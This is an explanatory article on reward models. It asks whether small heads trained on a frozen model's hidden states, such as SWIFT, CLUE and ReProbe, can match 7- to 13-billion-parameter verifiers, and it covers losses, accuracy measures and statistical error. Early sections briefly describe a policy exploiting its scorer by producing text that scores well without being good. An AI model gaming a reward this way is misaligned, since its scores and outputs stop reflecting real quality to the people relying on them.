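# Parameter count and accuracy in reward modelling: can small trained heads match billion-parameter verifiers?

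## Reward models, trained heads and ways of counting parameters

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response, usually text from a large language model, a score meant to track its quality or correctness. Most reward models are themselves language models with billions of parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and running one adds computation for every answer it scores. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are often at least as large as the model they support. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that a much smaller trained part, with thousands or a few million weights, equals or beats reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. This part takes as input the internal states of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Whether these results show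 anything about the effect of size depends on which weights one counts and how one measures accuracy.

### What the scores are for

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses to one question and the system keeps the response with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made this a standard method for mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone and trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict the label. "Verifier" is the usual name for a reward model whose score is meant to track correctness. With 100 solutions to choose from at test time,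 a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

Reward models are also used in training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used reinforcement learning to make the policy more likely to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, partly to stop it producing text unlike the reward model's training data. Training is a harder test of a scorer than selection, because the policy changes in response to the score and may end up producing text that scores well without being good. Selection has a milder form of this problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to about 400 and then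 fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score well.

The third use is monitoring. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists flagging a response when any token's score drops below a threshold as one way to use token-by-token scores. Monitoring requires scores that are comparable across questions, whereas best-of-N selection only requires ranking the answers to a single question correctly.

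### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model scores a complete response, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a line of reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on 800,000 human labels, which marked the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their outcome model needed no human labels because a program could check final answers. To rank solutions with the PRM, they multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a ten-step solution with 0.95 at every step scores about 0.60.

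The process model did better, solving 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. But the two models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues did not treat that result as a fair comparison of the two kinds of supervision. They ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed, and process supervision still did better. This may be partly because a check of the final answer marks a solution correct even when it reaches that answer by faulty reasoning.

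*VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off in reinforcement learning between checking the final answer and scoring each step. Checking the final answer is reliable but doesn't show which steps helped. Step scores give denser feedback, but they come from a learned model that can be biased or exploited. Even so, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process reward models (PRMs) central both to selecting answers at test time and to assigning credit to steps in training.

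*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that one can train an outcome reward model or a process reward model (PRM) without collecting data under the matching kind of supervision. A common shortcut for PRMs is to have a policy complete the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. This removes the need for a human annotator, but the label then measures the chance of success from that step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid.

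### Backbone and head

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

Developers turn such a model into a reward model by adding a head, a small trained module that converts hidden states into a score. The pretrained model underneath is called the backbone. Stiennon and colleagues began with a model already trained to summarise and added "a randomly initialized linear head", which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual reward model as a shallow neural network on the last layer of a pretrained language model. The textbook's sample code applies one linear layer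 to the last token's final hidden state. On a backbone the size of Llama 3.1 8B, that head has 4,096 weights and one bias. Cobbe and colleagues used an even smaller head, with just two parameters, a gain and a bias, applied to the model's output for one reserved token.

A conventional reward model of 8 billion parameters already has a tiny head, but it differs from the newer scorers in that training also changes the backbone. Training uses errors in the score to adjust both the head and the billions of weights below it, until the hidden states themselves suit the scoring task. With a frozen backbone, training fits only the head, which many papers then call a probe. Methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fall between the two. They train small matrices added inside the backbone, which keeps the number of trained weights low but still changes the hidden states.

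The backbone, the model whose hidden states the head uses, can be the policy itself or a second model. The policy's states already exist once it has written its answer, but a second model has to process the answer from the beginning.

The idea that a frozen model's states contain usable information about truth predates its use in reward modelling. Piotrowski and colleagues trace the general technique of probing to Alain and Bengio, and cite Azaria and Mitchell (2023) among the many studies that predict from hidden activations whether a model's statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched without labels for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. Across 6 models and 10 question-answering datasets, the answers they recovered were on average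 4% more accurate than those the models generated when prompted directly. A linear head only computes a weighted sum of numbers produced by the backbone, so when it succeeds, much of its success is due to the backbone.

### Two losses

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the scores improve. For preference data, where each example is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, the standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to

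$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score, and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to both changes nothing, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A model trained this way may therefore rank the answers to each question well but have no fixed threshold that separates good answers from bad ones across questions, which makes it awkward to use as a monitor.

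For answers with a label $z$, equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[z \log \sigma(r) + (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(r))\big].$$

This loss needs no pairs, and it puts the score on an absolute scale because $\sigma(r)$ estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A PRM with correct/incorrect labels uses the same expression at the end of each step. The exact form seems to matter little, since Cobbe and colleagues trained with squared error and reported that cross-entropy made a negligible difference. Neither formula depends on the model that produces $r$, so the same loss can fit a few thousand weights or 8 billion.

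### Three measures of accuracy

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of test questions on which the highest-scoring of N responses is correct. It measures the accuracy a user of best-of-N selection gets, but it depends on the policy and on N. Picking a response at random gives the policy's ordinary accuracy, and no scorer can exceed the share of questions with at least one correct response among the N. Lightman and colleagues also compared their models with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model. Their outcome model was only slightly more accurate than majority voting.

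Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the scorer ranks the response labelled better above the other. Random guessing gives 50%. When the labels are human preferences, the practical ceiling can be well under 100% because people disagree. In the summarisation study of Stiennon and colleagues, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Good pairwise accuracy also does not guarantee good selection. If the scorer gives a wrong answer the highest score among 64 responses, that answer is selected, however well the scorer orders the other 63.

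The third measure, PR-AUC, is useful when errors are rare. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the scorer flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall and usually lowers precision, and PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reasoning steps are wrong, and a scorer flags 100 steps, 40 of them wrong. Precision is 40%, so most flags waste a reviewer's time, even though recall is 80% and only about 6% of the sound steps are flagged. The better-known area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, can make such a scorer look better than it is. Random guessing gets a ROC-AUC of 0.5 regardless of the error rate, but its PR-AUC is roughly the error rate, here 0.05, so PR-AUC figures from datasets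 with different error rates are not directly comparable.

### Three ways of counting size

Trainable parameters are the weights that change when the scorer is trained. Total parameters are all the weights needed to produce a score, including those of a frozen backbone. Added computation is the computation needed for scoring beyond what the policy already used to generate the response.

SWIFT, a linear scorer from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, shows how far apart the three can lie. For every token it produces two outputs, a score and a weight for averaging that score with the others. On Llama-3.1-8B it takes in the hidden states of all 32 layers and of the embedding layer, which makes 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers:

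$$2 \times 33 \times 4{,}096 = 270{,}336,$$

plus two biases. Against a reward model of 7 billion parameters that is about 0.004%, in line with Guo and colleagues' own figure of less than 0.005%. It is also some 66 times the size of the linear head on a conventional reward model with the same backbone. And none of those 270,000 weights can produce a score until Llama-3.1-8B has computed the hidden states, which takes about 8 billion more. By total parameters, SWIFT is slightly larger than a 7-billion-parameter rival.

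A head can save real work only on the third count, and only if the backbone is the policy. The table gives the three counts for answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Scorer | Trainable parameters | Total parameters | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained 8-billion-parameter reward model | about 8 billion | about 8 billion | one pass of a second model over the answer |
| Head of SWIFT's size on a frozen second model of 8 billion | about 270,000 | about 8 billion | one pass of a second model, plus the head |
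| Head of SWIFT's size on the policy itself | about 270,000 | about 8 billion | the head alone, if the system has kept the hidden states |

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for small reward models, with under 0.6 million parameters, trained on frozen embeddings (hidden states used as a summary of the text). They point out that generation already produces the embeddings, so writing and scoring an answer need one pass of a language model instead of two. By their own account, this cuts computation time by less than half, because the policy still has to write the answer. In their experiments, however, one 2-billion-parameter model supplied the embeddings for answers from three different policies, which means an extra pass for the two larger policies. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting hidden states during generation can slow a system down significantly.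 Trainable parameters are also not always easy to count. Their verifier, for example, is a collection of decision trees and has no weight matrix.

### How large a difference has to be

Many of the comparisons between heads and large reward models turn on a few percentage points, and the test sets are often small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger pool. If a scorer gets a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of that share is

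$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 56% to 64%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 2,400 questions.

If two scorers with accuracies near 60% are each tested on their own 500 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.2^2}$, or about 3.1 points, so a gap smaller than about 6 points could be chance. Usually both scorers are tested on the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the standard error smaller. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points and the threshold to a little over 4. A reader who has only the two accuracies cannot work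 out the correlation, and so has to treat a gap of 4 or 5 points as unsettled.

The rule assumes independent items, but several response pairs from one prompt, or several steps from one solution, are not independent. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The rule also treats the scorer as fixed. Retraining the same head from another random start, or on another sample of labels, can change its accuracy, and adding test questions does not measure that variation.

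## Answer selection: linear heads against 7- to 13-billion-parameter reward models

The most direct comparison between a small head and large reward models comes from SWIFT, the linear scorer with about 270,000 trained weights on Llama-3.1-8B. *Reward Inside the Model* (Guo, Wu and Yu, 2025) first called it ELHSR, for Efficient Linear Hidden State Reward, and that version was presented at a workshop on AI for mathematics. The later version, renamed SWIFT, adds three datasets and two reward models to the comparison. The *SWIFT* code release lists it as a paper at KDD 2026, a data-mining conference. SWIFT selects better answers than the large models in most of the reported comparisons, but much of its margin comes from training on data that match the test data.

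### From hidden states to a score

For each token $t$ of a response, SWIFT joins the hidden states of all layers end to end into one long vector $h_t$. A single linear map turns it into two numbers,

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tilde g_t \\ r_t\end{pmatrix} = W h_t + b,$$

where $W$ has two rows and $b$ has two entries. The number $r_t$ is the token's reward. A sigmoid squeezes the other number into a gate between 0 and 1, $g_t = \sigma(\tilde g_t)$, and the score of the whole response is the average of the token rewards, weighted by their gates:

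$$R = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, r_t}{\max\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,\ \epsilon\right)}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a response has three tokens with rewards of 2, −1 and −6. Their plain average is about −1.7. With gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is −4.7 because the last token gets 80% of the weight.

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. A program labels each final answer as correct or incorrect, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that label and $\sigma(R)$. Guo and colleagues hold back a fifth of the training data and stop training when the loss on that fifth has not improved for three passes. They average over all tokens because they think that a single token's state may miss much of the reasoning and that there is no objective way to divide a response into steps. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of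 Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues instead score each step separately.

A linear head can only work if the hidden states encode correctness in a simple form. Guo and colleagues tested this first, using Llama-3.1-8B's responses to MATH, a collection of competition problems. They averaged the hidden states over each response, reduced each layer's average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. It labelled about 80% of held-out responses correctly at every layer, on a task where the policy gets roughly half its answers right. Part of that accuracy may come from detecting hard questions. A classifier based only on question difficulty would label many responses correctly but be useless for best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer the same question.

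In the examples Guo and colleagues print, the largest contributions to the score (gate times reward) come from numbers, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the response. In one example, the question is how long a download takes if a forced restart at 40% means starting over. Llama-3.1-8B counted only the remaining 60% after the restart. The tokens containing this mistake contributed about −1.7 at most, while the final total contributed −10.6 and the end marker −18.7. SWIFT correctly gave the answer a low score, but the token contributions did not show where the error was. SWIFT is therefore an outcome reward model, even though it computes a reward for every token.

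### The comparison with large reward models

The responses came from three policies: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Three of the six datasets are mathematical: GSM8K, MATH and AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra problems). The others are Imbue Code Comprehension (questions about short pieces of code), HellaSwag (picking the most sensible continuation of a text) and CoinFlip (yes-or-no questions about a coin after a series of flips). For every pair of policy and dataset, Guo and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 6,000 training questions and trained a separate head. They tested each head on 500 other questions with N set to 4, 16 and 64.

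Guo and colleagues also scored the same test responses with six published reward models, which they left unchanged. EurusRM-7B, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, Starling-RM-7B and UltraRM-13B score complete responses, while RLHFlow-8B-Deepseek and Math-Shepherd-7B are process reward models. As a control, they fine-tuned Eurus on the responses used to train SWIFT, again separately for each policy and dataset. The table gives best-of-N accuracy in per cent for SWIFT, the control and two of the published models, averaged over the three policies and the three values of N.

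| Dataset | Skywork, 8 billion | Eurus, 7 billion | Eurus, fine-tuned | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT | 70.2 | 46.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.2 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| CoinFlip | 66.8 | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

SWIFT has the highest average on all six datasets. On MATH it leads Skywork, the closest of the published models, by an average of 4.6 points. The margin is 5.7 points on responses from Llama-3.2-3B, 6.5 on those from Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 on those from Ministral-8B. On AQuA-RAT, Skywork is slightly ahead on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, at 75.1% against 74.5%.

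Each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points, given 500 questions and accuracy near 60%. Averaging nine results reduces this error less than it would with nine separate sets of questions, because every policy answers the same ones. SWIFT's 9.3-point lead over Skywork on code comprehension is too large to be chance, but its 2.6-point lead on AQuA-RAT could be.

The results with Llama-3.2-3B matter most for the question of size. There, SWIFT has 180,000 trained weights on a backbone of about 3 billion parameters, so it is smaller than Skywork in both trained and total parameters. It averages 52.7% on MATH against Skywork's 47.0%, and 84.7% on GSM8K against 81.4%. Evidently, this accuracy does not require a scorer of 7 billion parameters or more if the smaller scorer can be trained on the policy and task at hand.

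Some of the other reward models are weak baselines. Starling and UltraRM build on Llama 2, an older generation than any of the three policies. Math-Shepherd was trained to check mathematics and scores 34.4% on CoinFlip. Outperforming these models shows little about what 7 to 13 billion parameters could achieve with a newer backbone and suitable data.

### How much of the gap matched data explains

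SWIFT trains on the same policy's responses to the same kind of question that it later scores. The published models had some overlap with the test (Eurus had trained on MATH and GSM8K questions), but Guo and colleagues did not adapt them to these policies. Fine-tuned Eurus makes it possible to split the gap between SWIFT and Eurus in two:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{SWIFT}} - A_{\text{Eurus}}}_{\text{whole gap}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{Eurus}})}_{\text{closed by the same labels}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{SWIFT}} - A_{\text{tuned}})}_{\text{still open}},$$

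where $A$ stands for average accuracy and "tuned" for Eurus after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Whole gap | Closed by the same labels | Still open | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.5 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 2% |
| GSM8K | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 86% |
| AQuA-RAT | 26.3 | 21.4 | 4.9 | 81% |
| Code comprehension | 20.9 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 62% |
| HellaSwag | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 57% |
| CoinFlip | 21.3 | 21.2 | 0.1 | almost all |

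On five of the six datasets, more than half of SWIFT's advantage over Eurus disappears once Eurus has trained on the same responses. On GSM8K and CoinFlip, the two then perform almost equally well. These results are consistent with the idea that a scorer of any size does better after training on the kind of response it will score.

Models trained on these labels may partly learn the rules of the test rather than how to judge reasoning. The AQuA-RAT prompt requires the policy to end with a single boxed letter, and a response that fails to do so is marked wrong. There is no reason to expect a published reward model to penalise that failure. When Eurus chose among Ministral's responses on AQuA-RAT, its accuracy fell from 48.4% with 4 candidates to 27.2% with 64, far below the 56.6% that Ministral gets with one response. After fine-tuning, its accuracy stayed near 71%. On CoinFlip, a yes-or-no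 task, Skywork's choices from Ministral's responses were right about a quarter of the time, half the rate of guessing. Formatting errors would explain both results, but Guo and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were due to formatting.

MATH is the exception, since the same labels barely helped Eurus. Eurus might have had little left to learn because it had already trained on MATH, but it had also trained on GSM8K and still gained 3.6 points there. Another possibility is that the policy's hidden states contain information about errors that a second model cannot recover from the text. That would be a real advantage of SWIFT's design, but it would come from access to those states, and a larger head with the same access might have it too.

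A third possibility is that the fine-tuning was weak. Guo and colleagues, citing limited resources, used low-rank adaptation with a rank of 4. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, that means training two smaller matrices with 32,768 weights in total, instead of all 16.8 million. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to a tenth of SWIFT's, and they report no search for a better value.

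The control also trained on pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, so questions whose eight responses were all correct or all incorrect contributed nothing. If each remaining question supplied one pair, a pass over the data covered at most 12,000 of the 48,000 responses, whereas SWIFT's loss doesn't require pairs and can use them all. The pairwise loss itself is less likely to be the problem, because SWIFT's MATH average fell only from 57.5% to 57.0% when Guo and colleagues trained it with a purely pairwise loss.

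The control's AQuA-RAT average also rose from 66.9% to 67.9% between the two versions of the paper, and one of the nine results behind it rose by 4.2 points, while SWIFT's figures stayed the same. Remaining gaps of 3 or 5 points are hard to interpret when retraining the control can change a result that much. A stronger control would probably close more of the gap, so the shares in the table more likely understate the effect of matched data than overstate it.

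### Training data shrink far less than parameters

SWIFT's saving in training data is much smaller than its saving in parameters. Each head trains on 48,000 scored responses (6,000 × 8). By Guo and colleagues' count, Skywork trained on 80,000 pairs, or 160,000 responses. Eurus had about 1.2 million responses, Starling 1.3 million and UltraRM 1.5 million. The large models have between 22,000 and 72,000 times as many trained parameters as one SWIFT head, but used between 3 and 31 times as much data.

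Even the data ratio overstates SWIFT's advantage, because every policy and every dataset needs a new head. The experiments used 18 heads at 48,000 responses each, or 864,000 in all, more than five times Skywork's total. Guo and colleagues accept that each policy needs its own head but call the cost negligible because the head is so small. That is fair when a program can check the answers, as it could here, but not when people have to judge them, because a small head doesn't make labels cheaper.

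Accuracy was also still rising at 6,000 training questions. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that SWIFT would improve with more data, which is probably right, so a user who wants the best results has reason to collect more than 48,000 responses.

### Majority voting is missing

The six-dataset version of the SWIFT paper does not compare SWIFT with majority voting, which requires neither labels nor access to hidden states. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, accuracy rises from 47.2% for one response to 62.6% when SWIFT chooses from 64. Voting over the same 64 responses would probably have produced some of this 15.4-point gain. Without a voting result, it is unclear how much the trained head adds in practice, if anything.

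The omission also affects the large models. Starling picked a correct answer from 64 Ministral responses to MATH questions 47.0% of the time, while a single response is correct 51.0% of the time. Almost any sensible voting rule would be more accurate than a reward model that does worse than a random choice. If voting also beat Skywork and Eurus on these test sets, SWIFT's higher accuracy than theirs would be weak evidence that a reward model is worth using for these tasks. This is a real possibility, because Lightman and colleagues found that their outcome model was only slightly better than voting.

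### What the head needs

Removing the gate lowers SWIFT's average accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%, with a loss in all nine combinations of policy and N. Without the gate, the score is just a linear function of the average hidden state, but the head still averages 1.9 points more than Skywork. The gate thus accounts for 2.7 of the 4.6 points by which the full head leads Skywork on MATH.

Most layers are unnecessary too. Guo and colleagues trained a version for Llama-3.1-8B on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 alone, which cut the number of trained weights eightfold, to about 33,000. It averaged 74.5% across the three mathematical datasets, against 74.6% for the full head. Individual results differed more. With 64 candidates, the smaller head was 2.6 points worse on MATH and 1.4 points better on GSM8K. Neighbouring layers seem to hold much the same information, which would explain why the average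 barely changed.

For models whose hidden states are not available, Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on logits, the numbers a language model assigns to every possible next token before it picks one. This version scores 52.8% on MATH, 85.8% on GSM8K and 69.9% on AQuA-RAT, almost the same as Skywork and between 2.9 and 4.7 points below the full head. A language model computes its logits from the last layer's normalised hidden state with one linear map, so a linear head on logits can use roughly the same information as a linear head on the last layer. The full head's higher accuracy therefore suggests that earlier layers contain information about correctness that the last layer has lost or encodes less simply.

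Guo and colleagues also combined SWIFT with the large reward models in two ways. One method rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 across the N candidates and averages them. The other ranks the candidates by each score, assigns each candidate the worse of its two ranks, and picks the candidate with the best assigned rank. Both methods improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, with no significant gain on MATH. The scorers must therefore make partly different mistakes, which suggests that the small head misses some of what a large model can find in a response. But a combined system still has to run the large model, so it loses the main saving in computation.

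### Decision trees and stored averages

Piotrowski and colleagues' verifier, LiLaVe, also extracts a correctness score from the policy's hidden states, but it uses decision trees, which can combine their inputs non-linearly. Besides best-of-N selection, they used the score to decide when further computation is worthwhile. In conditional majority voting, the policy generates more responses and takes a vote only if its first answer scores poorly. In conditional self-correction, the policy revises its answer if the score is low.

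If 70% of first answers pass the threshold and each of the others triggers 15 more responses, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.5 responses per question, against 16 for a system that always votes. Like monitoring, this saving depends on scores that are comparable across questions. Piotrowski and colleagues report that these methods made smaller language models significantly more accurate and more efficient, with a small fraction of the computation that a conventional verifier needs. Their use of the score also means that a small verifier can be useful alongside voting without outperforming it.

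The most minimal design is from Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*. It applies to reasoning models, which write a marked block of reasoning before the final answer. CLUE takes the hidden states of all $L$ layers at the end of that block and subtracts those at its start:

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}.$$

The subtraction is meant to remove the influence of the prompt and leave the change that the reasoning produced. Liang and colleagues average these differences over 10,000 correct responses to get a matrix $V_{\text{succ}}$, and over 10,000 incorrect ones to get $V_{\text{fail}}$. The distance from a new response to either average is

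$$d(\Delta h, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta h_l - V_l \rVert_2,$$

the ordinary straight-line distance in each layer, averaged over the layers. CLUE labels a response correct if it lies closer to $V_{\text{succ}}$, and for selection it ranks responses by that distance alone.

Liang and colleagues describe CLUE as having no trainable parameters, and no step-by-step optimisation takes place. It does store two averages that depend on labelled examples. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, these contain 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, nearly as many as SWIFT has weights. The two methods are also closer mathematically than they look. With squared distances, the difference between the two would be

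$$\lVert x-a\rVert^2 - \lVert x-b\rVert^2 = -2x\cdot(a-b) + \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2,$$

which is linear in $x$. CLUE's classifier uses unsquared distances, so it is only approximately linear, but it depends on much the same kind of structure in the hidden states. The main difference is that CLUE fixes the direction by averaging, while SWIFT searches for the direction that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

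The labelled examples came from older problems in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and from the harder part of MATH. Liang and colleagues tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 64 responses per question from three reasoning models. Unlike the SWIFT paper, theirs includes majority voting. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of voting among only the 16 responses that CLUE ranks highest.

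| Policy and test | One response | Vote over 64 | CLUE's first choice | Vote over CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
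| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

CLUE's first choice beats voting in four of the nine rows, ties in two and loses in three. On GPQA, which lies outside the mathematical training data, it loses with both larger policies. With Polaris it is less accurate than a single response picked at random. Voting among its top 16 responses is more dependable, since it never does worse than voting over all 64. So CLUE seems better at discarding poor responses than at finding the best one.

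The size of the benefit is uncertain. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so the largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, amounts to four problems. Even if CLUE solved every problem that voting had solved, a four-to-nothing split would occur by chance one time in eight. The other AIME gains are one or two problems. GPQA has more questions, but the largest gain there is 3.0 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

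Liang and colleagues also tested CLUE as a classifier of single responses and compared it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On Nemotron's AIME 2024 responses, CLUE was right 80.9% of the time and GPT-4o 58.6%. On Polaris's responses, CLUE was right 81.1% of the time and GPT-4o 80.1%, but labelling every response as correct would have been right 79.2% of the time. CLUE identified only about half of Polaris's wrong responses.

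Outside mathematics, on a mixed set of questions from fields such as physics, law and finance, CLUE was 60.4% accurate on Nemotron's responses, against 54.0% for GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues list 1,263 and 2,737 responses for that test, apparently correct and incorrect respectively. If so, labelling every response incorrect would have scored 68.4%. None of these tests includes a trained reward model of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so CLUE's results show that labelled hidden states can help with selection but not that they can replace such a model.

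CLUE's success also varied with the policy's training. It ranked responses well with Nemotron and Polaris, whose developers had used reinforcement learning. With two models trained to imitate example solutions, voting among CLUE's top choices barely matched ordinary voting or fell below it. Liang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning in the hidden states because it penalises wrong answers, while imitation training uses only good ones. To support this, they passed responses from an imitation-trained 7-billion-parameter model through Nemotron. Using Nemotron's hidden states, CLUE raised accuracy on those responses from 76.7% to 80.0%. That gain is a single problem on AIME 2024, and the four models differ in more than their training method, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

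## Step checking: ten-million-parameter heads against process reward models

SWIFT gives each response a single score, while a process reward model (PRM) also indicates which step went wrong. ReProbe is a small head meant to score individual steps. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) first tested the design in *Reasoning with Confidence*, where they called it UHead (uncertainty quantification head). In the ACL 2026 version, they renamed it ReProbe and added heads that use hidden states. They mainly claim that a head with fewer than 10 million parameters matches or beats PRMs up to 810 times larger. This claim holds up fairly well for finding wrong steps, especially outside mathematics, but is much weaker for choosing answers, where rules that need no training do about as well.

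### From tokens to a step score

The policy writes its reasoning as numbered steps, one per line, and the head scores each step separately. For every token $t$, the head receives a list of numbers $f_t$ from the frozen policy. Some heads use hidden states. Others use only the logits of the most likely next tokens and the attention weights for the one to three tokens just before $t$. Attention weights measure how strongly the policy's computation for one token draws on each earlier token.

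A linear layer $W$ converts each list to 512 numbers. One transformer layer then mixes information across the $m$ tokens of the step, the head averages the results, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a probability $p$ that the step is correct:

$$u_1,\dots,u_m = \mathrm{Transformer}(Wf_1,\dots,Wf_m), \qquad p = \mathrm{Classifier}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}u_t\right).$$

A linear layer that maps 4,096 numbers to 512 has about 2.1 million weights, nearly eight times SWIFT's total. A head limited to 10 million parameters can therefore use hidden states from only a few layers if it concatenates them, as SWIFT does. *HSRM* (2026), a later verifier for best-of-N selection, uses the policy's hidden state only at the end of each step, so it doesn't need to average over tokens.

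ReProbe scores a whole response as the lowest probability among its steps, so a response whose steps score 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.92 gets 0.40. This tends to favour short solutions, because every extra step is another chance of a low score.

### Labels from a judge model

Ni and colleagues took about 10,800 problems from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human step labels. The policy, Qwen3-8B in most experiments, wrote three solutions to each problem, about 32,000 in all. A judge model, either the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself, then marked every step as correct or incorrect. There are four versions of the head, one for each combination of the two kinds of input and the two judges.

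Ni and colleagues call the labels from Qwen3-8B self-supervised and say that the method needs no verifiable final answers. In both cases, however, the judge's prompt included a reference answer for every training problem. The experiments do not show how much worse Qwen3-8B's labels would be if it had to check its own reasoning without those answers.

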